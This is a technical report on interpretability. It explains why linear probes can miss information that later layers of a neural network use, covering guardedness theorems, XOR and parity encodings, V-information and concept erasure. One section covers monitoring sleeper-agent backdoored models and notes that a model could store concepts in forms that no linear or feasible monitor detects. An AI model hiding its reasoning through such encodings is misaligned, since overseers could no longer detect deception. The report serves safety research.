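# Information that later layers use but linear probes cannot detect

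## Activations, linear probes and what it means for a network to use information

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries a piece of information, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. Probes take little compute and work well for many concepts, and some safety researchers want to use them to watch for deception inside a running model. But a probe only takes a weighted sum of numbers, while the network's later layers apply nonlinear functions, so those layers can in principle use information that no linear probe finds. Whether trained networks do this is partly an empirical question and partly a question of what "carries" and "uses" mean.

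### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned during training, applies a nonlinear function and passes a new list on. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its *activation*. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, often 768 dimensions in a small model and several thousand in a large one. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate activation for each token position at each layer.

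Transformer layers do not replace the activation they receive. They add to it, and the running total at each position is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Unrolling the formula gives the input embedding plus everything that the layers so far have written, so a result written at layer 3 can sit in the stream until layer 20 reads it.

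A later layer's MLP can use information that a linear probe cannot detect. Each of its hidden units takes a weighted sum of the stream and, in the original design, sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. One unit is about as limited as a linear probe, but several together can compute more. Suppose the stream holds two bits, $a$ and $b$, and the task is to compute whether they differ (the XOR function). No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates the two matching cases from the two differing ones. Two hidden units are enough, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

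### The linear probe

The tool in its present form comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. At each layer $k$ of an image classifier they took the activation $h_k$ and fitted

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The network stays frozen, so training the probe does not change it. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

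They chose linear classifiers because the last layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier. The earlier layers transform the data into a form that a linear classifier can handle, and a linear probe measures how far this transformation has progressed. Linear probes were also practical because fitting a linear classifier with the usual loss is a convex problem, with no poor local optima. Probes with several layers lose that property. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probe's error fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last, with almost no increases between blocks.

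A linear probe measures the format of information, so that fall does not mean that deeper layers hold more information about the category. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing can lose information about the input but never add any. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

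Some researchers instead defend linear probes as an approximation of what the next stage of processing can extract. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) traces this argument to neuroscience and calls it reasonable in many settings, but objects that most layer-to-layer steps in language models are nonlinear. The XOR example illustrates this objection.

### Decodable and used

A concept is *linearly decodable* from an activation if a linear probe can recover it on examples the probe was not trained on. The network *uses* the information if changing only that information would change what later layers compute or output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call the first representation formation and the second representation use, and find that the literature often conflates them. Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier. Hu, Jiang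 and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its three hidden units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and the output copies the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ perfectly, even though that unit has no effect on the output.

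Decodability and use can come apart in the other direction as well. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer fine-tuned to count shapes. The model cuts an image into patches, gives each patch a token, and reads its answer from an extra "class token". At each depth Huang and Chang trained linear probes for the count. They also used *activation patching*, which means copying an activation from a run on one image into a run on another and seeing whether the answer changes. Their measurements supply an example of every combination:

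| | Linear probe recovers the count | Linear probe does poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Patching changes the answer** | Class token, final layers | Object patches, middle layers |
| **Patching does not change it** | Object patches, final layers | Class token, early layers |

This report is about the top-right cell, information that is used but not linearly decodable. Huang and Chang's example is suggestive but not conclusive. They took the activation of a shape in a two-object image and patched it onto the same shape in a one-object image. The answer changed from 1 to 2, so the activation must have carried information about the rest of the two-object image. But patching replaces the whole activation, so something other than the count may have changed the answer. When the source image had three or four objects, the patched answer often moved towards the true count without reaching it. The probes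 also had only about 750 training images, with 768 numbers in each activation, and a probe with more data might have done better.

Researchers test for use mainly through patching and *concept erasure*. Concept erasure edits activations so that a chosen class of probe can no longer recover a concept, and researchers then check what the model can still do. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) applied a simple form of erasure to networks that solve Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could read many task variables from the activations, but deleting the probes' directions had effects comparable to those of random controls. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour does not prove that information went unused, since the network may hold a second copy or reach the answer in another way.

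### Not yet computed, or stored nonlinearly

The phrase "used but not linearly decodable" can mislead, because information can be present in activations and still take a lot of computation to extract. A later layer computes its result from earlier activations, so the result is a function of them and in that sense was already present in them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for BERT, an early transformer language model. Under the mild assumption that no two sentences produce identical activations, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Giving every sentence its own serial number would preserve just as much, as *Conditional probing* (2021) notes.

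*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) correctly concludes that a model can use a property at an activation only if the property can be extracted from it. But the function that extracts it may be as complicated as all the remaining layers combined. Read literally, then, "used but not linearly decodable" describes nearly everything a network has yet to work out. For example, a linear probe after the first block of ResNet-50 was wrong 94% of the time. The later layers found the category from that same activation, and it would be odd to say that the first block had hidden it.

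When a linear probe fails to detect a concept, the concept may be *not yet computed* or *stored nonlinearly*. It is not yet computed if the activation contains only the inputs that later layers will use to compute it. It is stored nonlinearly if the network has already computed it and encoded it in a form that a later layer can read but a linear probe cannot. Only nonlinear storage is a hidden channel in the strong sense, because the network already holds a result that the observer misses.

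The two bits from earlier show how small the difference can be. Let $a$ record whether a sentence is a question and $b$ whether it is in French, and let a later layer act on whether $a$ and $b$ differ. The network has not yet computed that comparison. Suppose instead that an early layer computes some bit $c$, takes an unrelated bit $a$ from the input that is 0 as often as 1, and writes $b = a \text{ XOR } c$ into the stream. Then $c$ is *linearly guarded*, meaning that a linear probe for it does no better than a constant guess, but the same two hidden units as before recover it exactly. The activations at that layer can look identical in both cases, so a researcher has to examine the earlier layers to tell them apart.

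### Ordinary reasons for a probe to fail

Most failed probes have ordinary explanations that don't involve a hidden encoding. Barez and colleagues list "concluding that a property is not encoded" from low probe accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing.

The probe may be at the wrong layer. Lee and colleagues describe a study of concepts such as refusal and sycophancy in which linear probes on a 28-layer model worked best at layer 15, and other studies in which sentiment probes worked best in the middle of the network and got worse in later layers. The probe may also be at the wrong token position. In the counting network, a probe on the class token passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, while probes on the object patches were still doing poorly.

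The labels can also differ more subtly from what the network represents. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) examined a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for the state of each square did badly, while a two-layer nonlinear probe did much better, though it gained almost nothing on an untrained network. These results suggested that the trained network stored the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues later changed the labels, as Lee and colleagues recount. Linear probes scored 62–75% when distinguishing black stones from white, but 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Because the players alternate, a stone's colour is again an XOR, this time of whose stone it is and whose turn it is. The network did not need to compute the colour, and a nonlinear probe could compute it by combining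 the two.

A probe trained on too little data can miss information that is provably present. Pimentel and colleagues showed that BERT's activations cannot contain less information about a word's part of speech than a fixed look-up table of word vectors. Yet they estimated less information in BERT's activations than in the table for six of eleven languages, including Tamil, where the gap was 3.5% and they had 6,329 training words. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the mapping from a finite training set.

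Using a more powerful probe does not fully solve the problem. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that if a probe can represent any function, its success may come from its own power and not from the activations. Researchers guard against this with *control tasks*, which train the probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it can learn by itself. Pimentel and colleagues disputed the distinction between a probe learning a task and an activation encoding it. They argued that the two are the same in information-theoretic terms, so researchers should always use the best probe available. But their theorem implies that a perfect probe reveals facts about language and nothing about BERT, and they ended by asking for a rigorous measure of "ease of extraction".

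### The linear representation hypothesis

How much a failed linear probe matters depends on how networks usually store information. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that they encode features as directions in activation space, so that moving further along a direction means more of the feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which popularized the idea, already noted that whether a representation counts as linear depends on how the features are defined. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative.

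Researchers have since found counterexamples to the strong form. Lee and colleagues list days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, and token position in a recurrent network, which takes a concentric form. They also object that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, since any feature that fails the test can be excluded from the "some" that the claim covers. They propose stating each claim for a single model, layer, feature and dataset.

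Neither form determines whether a linear probe can read a feature. If the days of the week are stored as seven points spaced around a circle, they don't lie along a single direction, but a linear classifier can still identify the day because a straight line can separate any one point from the rest. A feature that has its own direction can still be hard to read, because networks may store more features than they have dimensions, and the directions then overlap and interfere. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore treats linear storage and linear readability as separate assumptions, and proves a quantitative gap between what linear and nonlinear decoders can achieve. Smith also raises the possibility that some knowledge never appears in an activation at all. For example, a chess-playing network might move its knights correctly through a combination of circuits and heuristics,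 without storing a rule that a probe could find.

### What depends on this for monitoring

People who monitor models through their activations mostly want detection, which only requires that a concept be decodable. Barez and colleagues describe a test on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector was a single direction, which the researchers found by averaging activations on short exchanges in which the assistant says it is doing something dangerous and subtracting the average for exchanges in which it says it is not. They used no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour to build it. The detector scored an AUROC above 99%, meaning it ranked a random triggered input above a random ordinary one more than 99 times in 100.

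The researchers' explanation was that triggered and ordinary inputs produced such different activations that the difference showed up along many directions. This may not be true of the next model. Someone can investigate when a linear monitor raises an alarm, but the absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the model would have kept the relevant information in a linearly readable form. Training might even discourage the model from doing so. Alain and Bengio ended their 2016 paper by proposing to train a network so that certain layers become useless to linear classifiers, and asked whether this would handicap the model or whether it "would simply adjust without any trouble".

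## The mathematics of what a linear probe can miss

A linear probe cannot detect a concept in a layer's activations if every class of the concept has the same average activation. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved this in *LEACE* while designing a way to delete concepts from language models. The classes' activations can still differ in other ways, and a later layer with a few nonlinear units can use those differences.

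### The equal-means theorem

Let $X$ be the activation for a randomly drawn input and $Z$ its label, one of $k$ classes. A linear predictor turns an activation $x$ into one score per class, $\eta(x) = b + Wx$, and a loss $\mathcal{L}(\eta, z)$ measures how bad those scores are when the true class is $z$. The theorem covers every loss that is convex in the scores, which means the loss at the average of two sets of scores is never more than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes, is convex, and so is squared error.

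The benchmark is the best constant guess, which ignores the activation. Under cross-entropy it gives each class a probability equal to its frequency. $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss the researcher picks. Belrose and colleagues proved that these statements are equivalent:

1. $X$ linearly guards $Z$.
2. Every class has the same mean activation, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] = \mathbb{E}[X]$.
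3. Every coordinate of $X$ has zero covariance with every class label.

The step from equal means to guardedness uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Take any linear predictor and look at the examples of one class $z$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X), z) \mid Z=z] \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(\mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid Z=z], z) \;=\; \mathcal{L}(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=z], z) \;=\; \mathcal{L}(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X], z)$$

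The inequality is Jensen's. The first equality holds because the predictor is linear, and the second because the class means are equal. The scores $b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ are the same for every class, so they are a constant guess. Averaging over the classes shows that the predictor's loss is at least that of this constant guess, and so at least that of the best one. A linear predictor can do no better on the real activations than it would if each were replaced by its class mean, and here all the class means are the same.

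For the reverse direction, suppose the best constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy. Then no small change to the weights away from $W=0$ can lower the loss, so the gradient there is zero. Write $p_i$ for the frequency of class $i$. The gradient for that class's weights is

$$p_i\,\mathbb{E}[X] - p_i\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i]$$

and it vanishes only if the class mean equals the overall mean. If some class mean lay elsewhere, tilting the weights slightly towards it would help.

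The covariance version follows from one identity. Let $Z_i$ be 1 for inputs in class $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then $\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Z_i) = p_i(\mathbb{E}[X_j \mid Z=i] - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, which is zero exactly when the mean of $X_j$ in class $i$ equals its overall mean.

A researcher can therefore check for linear guardedness by computing the class means, without training a probe. For a concept with two classes, everything a linear probe can use shows up in the difference between the two mean vectors, which is zero if the concept is linearly guarded. The sleeper-agent detector described earlier was a difference between two class means.

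### Two bits on two axes

Suppose the residual stream holds two independent bits, $a$ and $b$, on separate axes. Each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Let $Z = ab$, which is $+1$ when the bits match and $-1$ when they differ. This is the earlier XOR example, with XOR written as multiplication.

The four possible activations are the corners of a square. The matching corners are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, with mean $(0,0)$. The differing corners are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, also with mean $(0,0)$. By the theorem, $Z$ is linearly guarded. A logistic regression trained on unlimited data will set its weights to zero and give every input a probability of one half. Two hidden units of the next layer nonetheless compute $Z$ exactly:

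$$ab = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) - 1$$

When the bits match, $a+b$ is $2$ or $-2$, one unit outputs 2, and the total is 1. When they differ, $a+b$ is 0, both units output 0, and the total is $-1$.

No linear probe can beat chance on loss here, but one can on accuracy. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem does not cover it. The rule "answer *match* only if $a+b > 1$" separates one corner from the other three with a straight line and is right on three of the four. Logistic regression does not learn this rule because the gain on three corners does not outweigh the loss from a confident mistake on the fourth. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023) describes a classifier that is always right but gives the correct class a probability only slightly above one half, so its cross-entropy is almost that of a coin flip.

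Guardedness also depends on the data. If a researcher keeps only the inputs with $b=+1$, then $Z$ equals $a$ and a linear probe reads it perfectly. Unbalanced bits have a milder form of the same effect, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a, ab) = \mathbb{E}[b]\,(1 - \mathbb{E}[a]^2)$$

If $b$ is $+1$ on 60% of inputs and $a$ is balanced, the covariance between $a$ and the product $ab$ is 0.2, so a linear probe can partly predict the product from $a$. Few things split evenly in natural data, so linear probes will often slightly detect a concept that a network stores as a product.

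*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tests for this by fitting separate linear probes within each class of the model's main task after a method has erased a concept from the activations. On Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labelled by gender and profession, most erasure methods passed the ordinary linear test but still left high leakage within classes.

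### One axis, with the concept in the distance from zero

A concept stored in a single coordinate can be linearly guarded and still be usable by later layers. Suppose $x$ is 0 when the concept is absent, and $+2$ or $-2$ equally often when it is present. A network might plausibly store "this number is far from what was expected" this way. Both class means are 0, so the concept is linearly guarded, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ separates the classes because it equals 0 when the concept is absent and 2 when it is present.

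The two-bit example has the same structure along the diagonal $a+b$, where matching pairs lie at $\pm 2$ and differing pairs at 0. Both hidden units depend only on $a+b$. In each example, the concept lies along one direction, and a histogram of the activations along that direction would show it clearly. A linear probe fails because it can only treat a position further along the direction as having more of the concept.

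### Polynomial probes and matching moments

One remedy is to let the probe use squares and products of coordinates. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) shows exactly when this fails for predictors that are polynomials of degree $N$ in the activation's coordinates. A *moment* of order $n$ is the average of a product of $n$ coordinates, with repeats allowed, so the first-order moments are the means and the second-order moments add variances and covariances. If every moment up to order $N$ is the same in every class, no degree-$N$ predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss. Conversely, if no degree-$N$ predictor beats a constant guess under cross-entropy, all those moments are the same in every class.

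The proof is nearly the same as before. A degree-$N$ polynomial is a linear predictor applied to a longer list containing the coordinates and all their products up to degree $N$. The moment condition is that the class means of this longer list are equal.

A probe of degree 2 can separate the classes in both examples. In the two-bit case, the average of $ab$ is $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. In the single-axis case, the average of $x^2$ is 4 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

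The number of products grows quickly with their degree. An activation with 768 numbers has 295,296 squares and pairwise products, and about 76 million products of degree 3. Huang and Chang's training set, already small for a linear probe, would be far too small for a probe that used either set of products. Matching the low-order moments also does not guarantee that a concept is gone. When Quirke and Belrose equalised the means and covariances of image classes, some networks learned to classify from higher-order statistics that the editing had introduced.

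### Parity

For any degree, there is a concept that a probe of that degree misses but a small ReLU layer can compute. Take $n$ independent, balanced bits, each $\pm 1$ on its own axis, and let $Z$ be their product, or *parity*. $Z$ is independent of any $n-1$ of the bits, because the remaining bit is equally likely to make it $+1$ or $-1$. The product of any smaller group of bits therefore averages zero in both classes. Repeating a bit in a product adds no information, because its square is always 1. So the two classes have the same moments up to order $n-1$, and no probe of degree below $n$ does better than a constant guess. A probe of degree $n$ succeeds because it can use the product of all $n$ bits, which is $Z$.

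Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give an explicit layer of $n+1$ ReLU units whose weighted sum equals the parity on every input. It works because the parity depends only on $k$, the number of bits equal to $-1$, and $k$ is itself a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant. The units only need to build a zigzag that is $+1$ for even $k$ and $-1$ for odd $k$. For three bits, their four units contribute as follows:

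| $k$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(2k+1)$ | $-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2k-1)$ | $+8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2k-3)$ | $-12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2k-5)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | −12 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | −20 | 24 | −12 | −1 |

*Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that $n$ units are enough, which matches the two units used above for two bits. Every unit in the table takes its input along the same direction. The concept's values again alternate along one axis, now in $n+1$ bands, and a polynomial needs degree $n$ to rise and fall often enough to match them.

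The gap between loss and accuracy narrows as bits are added. A rule that gives every bit the same weight and uses the best cut-off is right 75% of the time for two bits, 62% for ten and 54% for a hundred. Shoshani and Shamir note that for $n$ bits, the advantage of such majority-type rules over guessing shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With randomly drawn weights, the advantage is almost always exponentially small.

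The paper's main theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, started from standard random weights and trained by slightly noisy gradient descent to maximise the correlation between output and parity. The correlation stays exponentially close to zero unless the number of steps is exponential in $n$. A nonlinear probe is usually a small network trained by gradient descent, so it may miss a parity that it has more than enough units to compute. When the bits are clean, Gaussian elimination can easily identify which of them enter the product, using a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bits.

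A nonlinear probe's failure must therefore be interpreted as cautiously as a linear probe's. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) tests erased activations with ten nonlinear classifiers (three runs of a small neural network and seven settings of a kernel method) and reports the highest accuracy that any of them reaches. In one comparison, earlier classifiers had failed to find information that was still there, which the paper attributes mainly to "training difficulty".

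### Products across token positions

The examples so far used an MLP layer at a single token position. Attention can compute products between positions. To decide how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, an attention head multiplies the activation at $i$ by a "query" matrix and the activation at $j$ by a "key" matrix, then takes the dot product of the results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, merge the two matrices, which gives the score

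$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

This is a *bilinear* function, meaning it is linear in either activation when the other is fixed. It expands into a weighted sum of products, each pairing one coordinate at $i$ with one at $j$. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains why heads attend where they do by using this bilinearity to split each score into contributions from pairs of features.

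Suppose position $i$ holds the bit $a$ and position $j$ holds $b$. If the query matrix picks out $a$ and the key matrix picks out $b$, the score is $c \cdot ab$ for some constant $c$. Suppose also that the head can attend to only one other position, which has a score of 0. A softmax turns the scores into shares of attention, and with $c=5$ position $j$ gets 99.3% when the bits match and 0.7% when they differ. If the head copies a fixed vector from $j$, position $i$ receives nearly all of it when the bits match and almost none otherwise, so a linear probe placed after this layer can read $Z$ at position $i$.

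Before the layer, a linear probe given both activations, $a$ and $b$, does no better than a constant guess. A probe given only one of them also fails, no matter how powerful it is, because $a$ and $b$ are each independent of $Z$. Studies that probe one position at a time therefore cannot find a concept of this kind.

The formula simplifies how real attention heads work. Kamath and colleagues point out that common position encodings make the merged matrix depend on the tokens' positions, and that many models rescale the residual stream before it reaches a head. The softmax also normalizes scores across positions, so a score affects attention only relative to the other scores.

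### Measuring information relative to a decoder

In the two-bit example the activation contains one full bit about $Z$ by the standard definition of information, and none that a linear probe can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that captures the difference. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, each of which turns an activation into probabilities for the classes. The family must also allow the predictor to ignore the activation. The uncertainty that remains after the best predictor in the family has used the activation is

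$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Z)\right]$$

and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the same quantity for predictors that receive no activation. The *V-information* is the reduction:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X)$$

Without the activation, the best prediction in the two-bit example gives each value of $Z$ probability 1/2, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is 1 bit. The theorem shows that the activation does not improve predictions in the linear family, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X)$ is also 1 bit and the V-information is 0. The quadratic family contains predictors that assign probability $1/(1+e^{-c\,ab})$ to $Z=+1$. With $c=5$ the remaining uncertainty is about 0.01 bits, and it tends to zero as $c$ grows, so the V-information for the quadratic family is 1 bit.

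If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. With linear regression and squared error, it equals $R^2$ times the variance of the target. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through processing. When the next layer computes $ab$ and writes it on its own axis, the linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit, though the layer adds no information about the input. Alain and Bengio's falling error curves show this kind of increase.

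Estimating V-information takes more data when the family of probes is larger. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from a finite sample. The bound grows with the richness of the family and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Measured V-information can therefore fall when a researcher switches from linear probes to a larger family that contains them, even though the larger family would extract at least as much with unlimited data.

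Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that reads the activation. They built a probe shaped like an attention head and trained it to recover the grammatical structure of English sentences from BERT. They estimated that a sentence carries 31.2 bits about its structure, of which the probe extracted 28.0. When they forced the query and key matrices to be identical, as earlier probes had in effect done, the best result dropped to 23 bits. These figures are upper limits on what a head could use, and the attention patterns of BERT's own trained heads did not much resemble grammatical trees.

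### A second classifier on top of a guarded activation

Linear guardedness can fail to protect a concept even from a component that is itself linear, such as a language model's output layer. Ravfogel and colleagues show this for *log-linear* classifiers, which compute linear scores and convert them to probabilities with a softmax. A linear probe cannot recover a linearly guarded concept from the scores, but choosing the class with the highest score is a nonlinear step, so the chosen class can still reveal the concept.

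A four-way linear classifier on the two-bit activation can score the four corners with $a+b$, $a-b$, $-a+b$ and $-a-b$, and the highest score identifies the corner. A second linear classifier that receives only the chosen label can then recover $Z$ without error by assigning two of the labels to $Z=+1$ and the other two to $Z=-1$. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this more generally for concepts that are constant within each of several regions bounded by flat surfaces. A language model's output layer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, which is more than enough labels to do this.

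They prove that no such leak occurs if the first classifier has only two labels and the activation is guarded against classifiers that output only two probability values. Applying a threshold to the output of another threshold is equivalent to applying a single threshold, so two stacked binary classifiers are no more powerful than one. The two-bit example does not meet the guarding condition, because the rule that cuts off one corner is right 75% of the time and extracts 0.19 bits if it assigns 75% probability to its predictions.

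Ravfogel and colleagues also tested leakage on BERT's activations for the biographies in Bias in Bios, after erasing gender with an earlier linear method. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked little about gender. The researchers then trained one classifier to pass gender through its labels to a second classifier. With four to eight labels, the second classifier recovered gender completely. This shows that a small stack of linear classifiers can recover an erased concept, but not that a classifier trained for some other purpose would do so.

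### Encodings that no feasible decoder reads

Each stronger family of probes still misses some information that an even stronger family could detect. For activations within a bounded range, this stops only when all moments match across the classes. The classes then have identical distributions, and the activation contains no information about the concept. *Obliviator* similarly argues that reshuffling the activations is not enough to erase a concept, because a decoder may be able to undo the reshuffling.

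Some information falls between these extremes because it is present but practically unreachable. Belrose and colleagues observe that, in the worst case, an activation could hold a concept in encrypted form, which no efficient decoder could read under standard assumptions in cryptography. Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA, a common encryption scheme. An RSA ciphertext completely determines its message, so the mutual information is intact, but the V-information is close to zero for any ordinary family of predictors until someone decrypts the ciphertext.

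Belrose and colleagues conjectured that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no tractable edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear decoder and keep the activation useful. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) has since given conditions that guarantee nonlinear guardedness. An encoder must produce a representation that is independent of the concept, and a decoder must be able to rebuild the activation from that representation and the concept's value. If the concept were encrypted, the first condition would be very hard to verify, because every feasible test would indicate independence even if the representation still depended on the concept.

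A later layer that acts on an encrypted concept must be able to decrypt it. The two-bit code is already a simple cipher, in which $b$ is the message $Z$ multiplied by a random key $a$. Because $a$ is stored alongside $b$, anyone who thinks of multiplying them can recover $Z$. Building a fixed key into the weights instead would not hide $Z$, since $b$ would then always equal $Z$ or always equal $-Z$, and a linear probe could read either. To hide it better, the network would need a real decryption procedure. Decrypting RSA in the usual way takes over a thousand multiplications of very large numbers, one after another, which is a poor fit for a single pass through a hundred layers, although lighter ciphers exist. Any such procedure would also have to be in the network's weights, so a researcher who has the weights could run it, even if activations and labels alone might never be enough to break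 the code.

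## Theoretical reasons trained networks would or would not use such encodings

Two hidden units can read a two-bit code, so almost any network could use one. But training reaches an encoding only if small steps towards it lower the loss, and giving the concept its own direction is simpler than using a nonlinear code. Most theoretical arguments favour the separate direction, though several apply only to a network's last layer or to networks with spare capacity.

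### The efficiency argument

*Toy Models of Superposition* gives the usual argument for linear encodings. A hidden unit's output is larger the better its input matches its weights, so layers naturally produce features that grow along a direction. Any unit in the next layer can use such a feature by giving it a weight. If a layer stored the feature nonlinearly, no single unit in the next layer could pick it out. The paper adds that representing features as directions helps generalisation, because weights learned for a feature in one context also work in others.

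In the two-bit code, a layer stores a concept $c$ as $b = ac$, next to an unrelated bit $a$, with every bit $\pm 1$. A later unit that would have read $c$ directly now needs two copies, one for inputs with $a=+1$, where $c$ equals $b$, and one for inputs with $a=-1$, where $c$ equals $-b$. Each copy learns from only half of the examples. Features in a crowded residual stream also interfere with one another, and the code amplifies this noise. If each stored bit has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the product of two bits has noise variance $2\sigma^2 + \sigma^4$, at least double. The code saves no space either, since $b$ takes up the axis that could have stored $c$.

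Storing one concept nonlinearly takes little extra capacity. An MLP that reads 768-number activations typically has 3,072 hidden units, so two more would hardly matter. The extra capacity adds up when many units read the concept, or when the network stores thousands of concepts this way. The efficiency argument therefore implies that widely used concepts get their own directions and that nonlinear storage, if it occurs, is most common for concepts that only a few units read. Researchers could check this by counting how many later units respond to each concept.

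*Toy Models* calls the inefficiency of nonlinear formats an "intuition" and lists as an open question whether models can use these formats effectively. Its experiments could not answer that question because its networks compress their inputs with a single linear map. The paper suggests training autoencoders (networks that compress their input into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it) with several layers on each side of the narrow one.

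### What the architecture requires

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, make a stronger claim, that the transformer architecture makes linear structure necessary. They assume that

- each layer adds its output to the residual stream;
- the matrices through which attention copies information, and the final "unembedding" matrix, act linearly on the stream;
- the model applies the same weights at every position and in every context;
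- the score of each possible next token is a linear function of the last activation.

They call a feature *communicable* if it takes the same value in at least two contexts and a fixed weighted sum of a linear component's outputs recovers it in every context. Their theorem holds that for every communicable feature there is a subspace, the same in all contexts, that contains everything in the activation relevant to the feature. The proof is short. By definition, some vector $w_f$ gives the feature's readout in context $c$ as

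$$o_f(c) = w_f^\top h(c)$$

and any part of the activation $h(c)$ perpendicular to $w_f$ leaves this readout unchanged.

The theorem's definition of a communicable concept excludes linearly guarded concepts, so the theorem cannot rule them out. Its assumptions also leave out the MLPs and the attention scores, the parts of a transformer that can read a nonlinear code. Even the linear copying path does not force a concept into linear form. If an attention head copies both $a$ and $b$ to another position, that position also has the information needed to compute their product.

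The argument does have force just before the unembedding, where a concept can raise or lower a token's score only through a weighted sum. Earlier proofs that derive linear structure from the softmax and the usual training loss have the same limit. Lee and colleagues point out that these proofs model only the final activation, so they cannot justify claims about intermediate layers.

Saurez and colleagues also ran an experiment that is more relevant to intermediate layers than the theorem is. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, against roughly 1% for guessing. In some other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded too. So when a nonlinear component reads the activations, they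 can take a form that a linear probe reads badly, and every intermediate layer of a transformer has nonlinear components above it. The experiment doesn't show that the model stored its answer nonlinearly, since the MLP may have done part of the division itself.

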